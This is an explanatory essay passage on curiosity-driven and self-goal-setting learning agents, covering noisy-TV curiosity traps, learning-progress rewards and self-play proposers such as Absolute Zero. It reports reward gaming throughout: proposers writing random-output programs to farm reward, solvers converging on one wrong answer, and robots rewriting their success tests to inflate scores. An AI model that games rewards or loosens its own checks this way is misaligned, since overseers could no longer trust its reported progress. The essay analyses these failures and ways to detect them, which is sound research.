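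One version of the agent, rewarded for surprise, scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, although it never received the score during training. In Breakout, for example, it tried to stay alive because losing the last life brings back the original wall of bricks, which it had already seen many times.

The rule fails when part of the world is random. Suppose a button switches a television to one of eight channels at random. The best possible model assigns each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press gives the agent a reward of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, however long it has been watching. Walking down a corridor that the model predicts with 99% confidence gives a reward of only 0.01.

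Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a maze with nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching the far room never found it, while agents also rewarded for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though agents sometimes still learned to reach the far room if the experiment ran long enough.

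One possible defence is to have the agent pay attention only to things its actions affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this doesn't help when the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then produce the noise.

An agent stuck in front of the television is gaming its reward, in Everitt and Hutter's terms, not tampering with it. Its predictions do fail, and it applies the designers' formula correctly. The formula is flawed because it uses surprise as a proxy for learning.

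### Learning progress

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give another example of the same fault. A robot that seeks surprise might keep running fast into a wall, because it can't predict exactly how it will bounce. Their remedy is to reward *learning progress*, meaning a fall in the robot's prediction errors. If $\bar e(t)$ is the average of its recent errors, its progress is

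$$L(t) = \bar e(t-\tau) - \bar e(t).$$

They typically average about 25 errors and compare the result with the average from 15 steps earlier. The television soon stops being interesting under this rule, because the agent's errors are as large after a thousand presses as after a hundred.

The simplest version of the rule can reward a robot when it has learned nothing. Suppose a robot's average error is 0.6 when it tries to grip objects and 0.1 when it watches a lamp. If it turns from the objects to the lamp, it records progress of 0.5. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that such switches can earn more reward than real improvement does. Their robot therefore sorts its experience into regions and compares its errors only with earlier errors in the same region. On a baby's play mat, it began with situations that were easy to learn and gradually moved on to harder ones.

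Later systems measure progress in what an agent can do instead of what it can predict. In Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, the agent is a language model that acts in a text-based world, and each goal combines an instruction with a starting situation. A second copy of the model estimates the agent's present chance of success, $C_t(g)$, at each goal. The agent then favours goals with high *absolute* learning progress,

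$$\mathrm{ALP}(g) = |C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)|,$$

where $C_{t-N}(g)$ is the estimate from $N$ updates earlier. The absolute value draws the agent back to skills it is losing. Suppose its success rates on three goals have gone from 0.95 to 0.96, from 0.20 to 0.50 and from 0.60 to 0.50. Their scores are 0.01, 0.30 and 0.10, so when the agent chooses by progress, it spends about 73% of its practice on the second goal and 24% on the third.

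Gaven and colleagues report that only their method let the agent fully master a large set of goals that changed during training. The agent still doesn't decide what success means, because a fixed function checks whether it has carried out each instruction.

Noise remains a problem for curious agents in general. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem and proposes another reward based on learning progress.

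### Problems that a model sets itself

A language model can also write its own exercises. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, one model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes programming problems, such as predicting what a program will output for a given input. As solver, it tries to answer them. The system runs the programs to find the right answers and rewards the solver for matching them. If the solver succeeds in a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposer receives

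$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer earns nothing for problems that the solver always or never solves, since the solver has little to learn from them. Zhao and colleagues say that the rule favours moderate difficulty, but the difficulty it rewards most depends on the number of attempts. If the solver has a chance $p$ of success on each of $n$ independent attempts, the proposer's expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$. This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26 with eight attempts, and about 0.06 with 64.

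The model trained without any human-written exercises, yet it scored an average of 1.8 points higher across coding and mathematics than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of them.

The rule measures difficulty at one moment, which is only a stand-in for learning. If the proposer submitted a program that prints 0 or 1 at random, the solver would always succeed about half the time, and the proposer would keep earning about half a point. Colas and colleagues had already pointed out that difficulty-based rules are vulnerable to this kind of randomness.

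In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with and without a filter against such programs. The filter ran each proposed program twice and accepted it only if both outputs were the same. With the filter, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, whichever rewards they used. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on things like the random order in which Python stores some data. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the success rate, even for problems that were never solved, so it may have encouraged such problems more than Absolute Zero's rule would.

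In some runs, the solver's reward was the share of its 16 answers that agreed with one another. Without the filter, the solver learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer nearly every time, which earned it almost the maximum reward. With the filter, learning was stable even under this reward.

Reliable checking doesn't guarantee worthwhile problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets its specification, and describes this as a "non-exploitable training signal". It reports steady improvement in writing verified programs. But in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty drifted towards artificially complicated theorems in long runs, even though Lean, a proof-checking program, verified every proof. More than 80% of them ended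 in a string of alternatives, such as "A or B or C".

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the *Guide*, which scores each new problem for its clarity and its relevance to an unsolved theorem. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward. With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. *CompassPlay* (2026) changes the difficulty reward by rewarding the proposer for where a problem moves the solver.

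### Who decides what counts

Colas and colleagues classify 27 autotelic systems. Designers supplied the success tests for 21 of them, and the other six learn their tests. The table includes two of these six, IMAGINE and DIAYN, along with three of the systems described above.

| System | What it chooses or writes | What decides success | What guides the choice of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | Which instruction to practise | A fixed function | Learning progress |
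| Absolute Zero | New programming problems | Running the program | A fixed difficulty rule |
| Bailey and colleagues' system | Simpler versions of unsolved theorems | Lean | Difficulty and the Guide's score |
| IMAGINE | Goals in words, including new combinations | A test learned from descriptions of its behaviour | Diversity |
| DIAYN | Which of several numbered skills to practise | A classifier that learns during training | Random choice |

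MAGELLAN chooses only its goals. Absolute Zero has slightly more control, because each program it writes determines a new set of correct answers, but it can't change what makes an answer correct.

IMAGINE and DIAYN do revise their criteria. In DIAYN, the agent tries to act so that a classifier can tell which skill it is practising from the states it visits. As the classifier learns, the same behaviour may go from failure to success. However, the designers fixed the larger aim of developing skills that are easy to tell apart, and the agent cannot assess whether those skills are worth having. EURISKO had more freedom than any of these systems, since it could alter both its Worth ratings and the rules that set them.

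*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about curious agents, autotelic agents and systems that generate their own environments. In all of them, "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". The Guide is an example. It is a language model, but the researchers instructed it to give lower scores to problems with the faults they had found in the proposer's work.

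### Two new tests for a tower

Suppose a robot that builds towers could rewrite its own success test. At first, an attempt passes if one block is stacked on another, and 30% of the robot's attempts pass. The robot then redefines "stacked" as "touching", so blocks that lie side by side also count. Its success rate rises to 95%, although it moves exactly as before.

A second robot starts with a success rate of 50%. It checks for a tower at the moment it lets go, and many of its towers fall over a second later. It decides that a tower must stand for five seconds, and its success rate drops to 20%, though its movements haven't changed either. The new test is also harder to program because it depends on a sequence of states. Colas and colleagues note that almost all the systems they review judge success from a single state.

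Both new tests still depend on the world. The first robot fails 5% of the time, when its blocks end up apart, and it can't make them touch just by deciding that they do. So we can't distinguish the two changes by checking whether the new test depends on the world.

The reasons for the two changes distinguish them. If the robots were trying to build towers, the five-second test refines that aim, because a tower that falls at once can't hold up another block, whatever happens to the success rate. The touching test defeats the aim, because nothing about towers is a reason to count blocks that lie side by side.

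It is tempting to use a shortcut and distrust any change that raises the score. But an agent may have several scores, and they need not move together:

| Measure | "Touching" | "Stands for five seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.20 |
| Absolute learning progress | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Reward under Absolute Zero's rule | 0.70 to 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.80 |

If a robot compared its success rates before and after each edit, absolute learning progress would treat both edits as signs of learning. The simplest version of Oudeyer and colleagues' rule makes a similar comparison between gripping and watching a lamp. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the stricter test earns more reward. The robot could also raise its reward by requiring the label on the top block to face the window. If this cut its success rate from 50% to 20%, it would earn the same 0.80 as the five-second test, even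 though the requirement has nothing to do with building better towers. Bailey and colleagues' proposer gradually did something similar when it made its theorems harder by adding alternatives.

Whether the success rate rises or falls therefore doesn't prove whether an agent rigged its test or revised it in good faith. If the second robot's camera had been missing towers in poor light, correcting the test would have made the test more accurate and raised the robot's success rate.

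### An easier test as a stepping stone

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to adopt an easier test. A third robot has tried a thousand times to build a tower that stands and always failed. Its learning progress is zero, and Absolute Zero's rule assigns the task no value. If the robot makes the same edit as the first robot and counts touching blocks as a success for a while, it can learn to bring one block to another, which it must do before it can put one on top of the other.

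Autotelic agents regularly use such stepping stones. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes agents that progress from easy goals to harder ones and reuse the skills they have acquired. Colas and colleagues mention a 2018 system in which an agent learning to reach for targets chose how precise it had to be, depending on where it was making progress. Choosing a looser tolerance made its own test easier to pass. Bailey and colleagues' proposer likewise writes simpler versions of theorems that the solver can't yet prove.

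In Bailey and colleagues' system, solving an easier problem never counts as solving the original theorem. Hindsight relabelling is similar. If the robot tries to build a tower and leaves two blocks side by side, it can learn from the attempt as a successful example of putting blocks side by side. It would be falsifying its record only if it also marked the attempt as a successful tower.

This suggests judging a change by what the agent can later do on the old test. Let $J_{\text{old}}(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s success rate on that test. After equal amounts of practice, we compare the policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ that the agent learned with the new test and the policy $\pi_{\text{same}}$ that it would have learned without the change:

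$$G = J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{same}}).$$

If the third robot ends up building standing towers in 40% of its attempts, while a copy that kept the old test does so in 5%, then $G = 0.35$ and the easier test has helped. The copy is needed because a robot may improve without changing its test. If the first robot went from 30% to 50%, as measured by the old test, while its copy reached 70%, the touching test would have held it back.

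Bailey and colleagues make this kind of comparison by measuring how many of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems the solver can prove with and without the self-set problems. By fitting curves to the results, they estimate that their system would eventually solve 7% more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning would. When they removed the Guide, the easier problems stopped helping, and they would not have seen this from the proposer's own reward.

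A good result on the old test doesn't show why the agent made the change. The first robot might accidentally learn to handle blocks more gently and so build better towers, even though it adopted the touching test only to raise its score. A sensible stepping stone can also fail, just as a piano student can practise scales for a month and play no better. So it also helps to check whether the agent keeps the old test and would return to it if the easier one stopped helping. A robot that deletes the old test can't return to it, and could keep calling the easier one temporary indefinitely.

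The original test can also be the one that needs correcting. The second robot might learn to place blocks so slowly that it sometimes runs out of time. Suppose 45% of its attempts now pass the original test, compared with 55% for a copy that never changed, so $G$ is −0.10. Suppose also that 40% of its towers stand for five seconds, compared with only 20% of the copy's. The robot has become better at building towers that stay up, but we can see this only if we judge it by what the original test was meant to measure.

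Even that doesn't help if the robot's goal changes from building towers to arranging its blocks by colour. Like the chess program that switched to music, it would then fail any test of its old goal, however good its reasons for the change.
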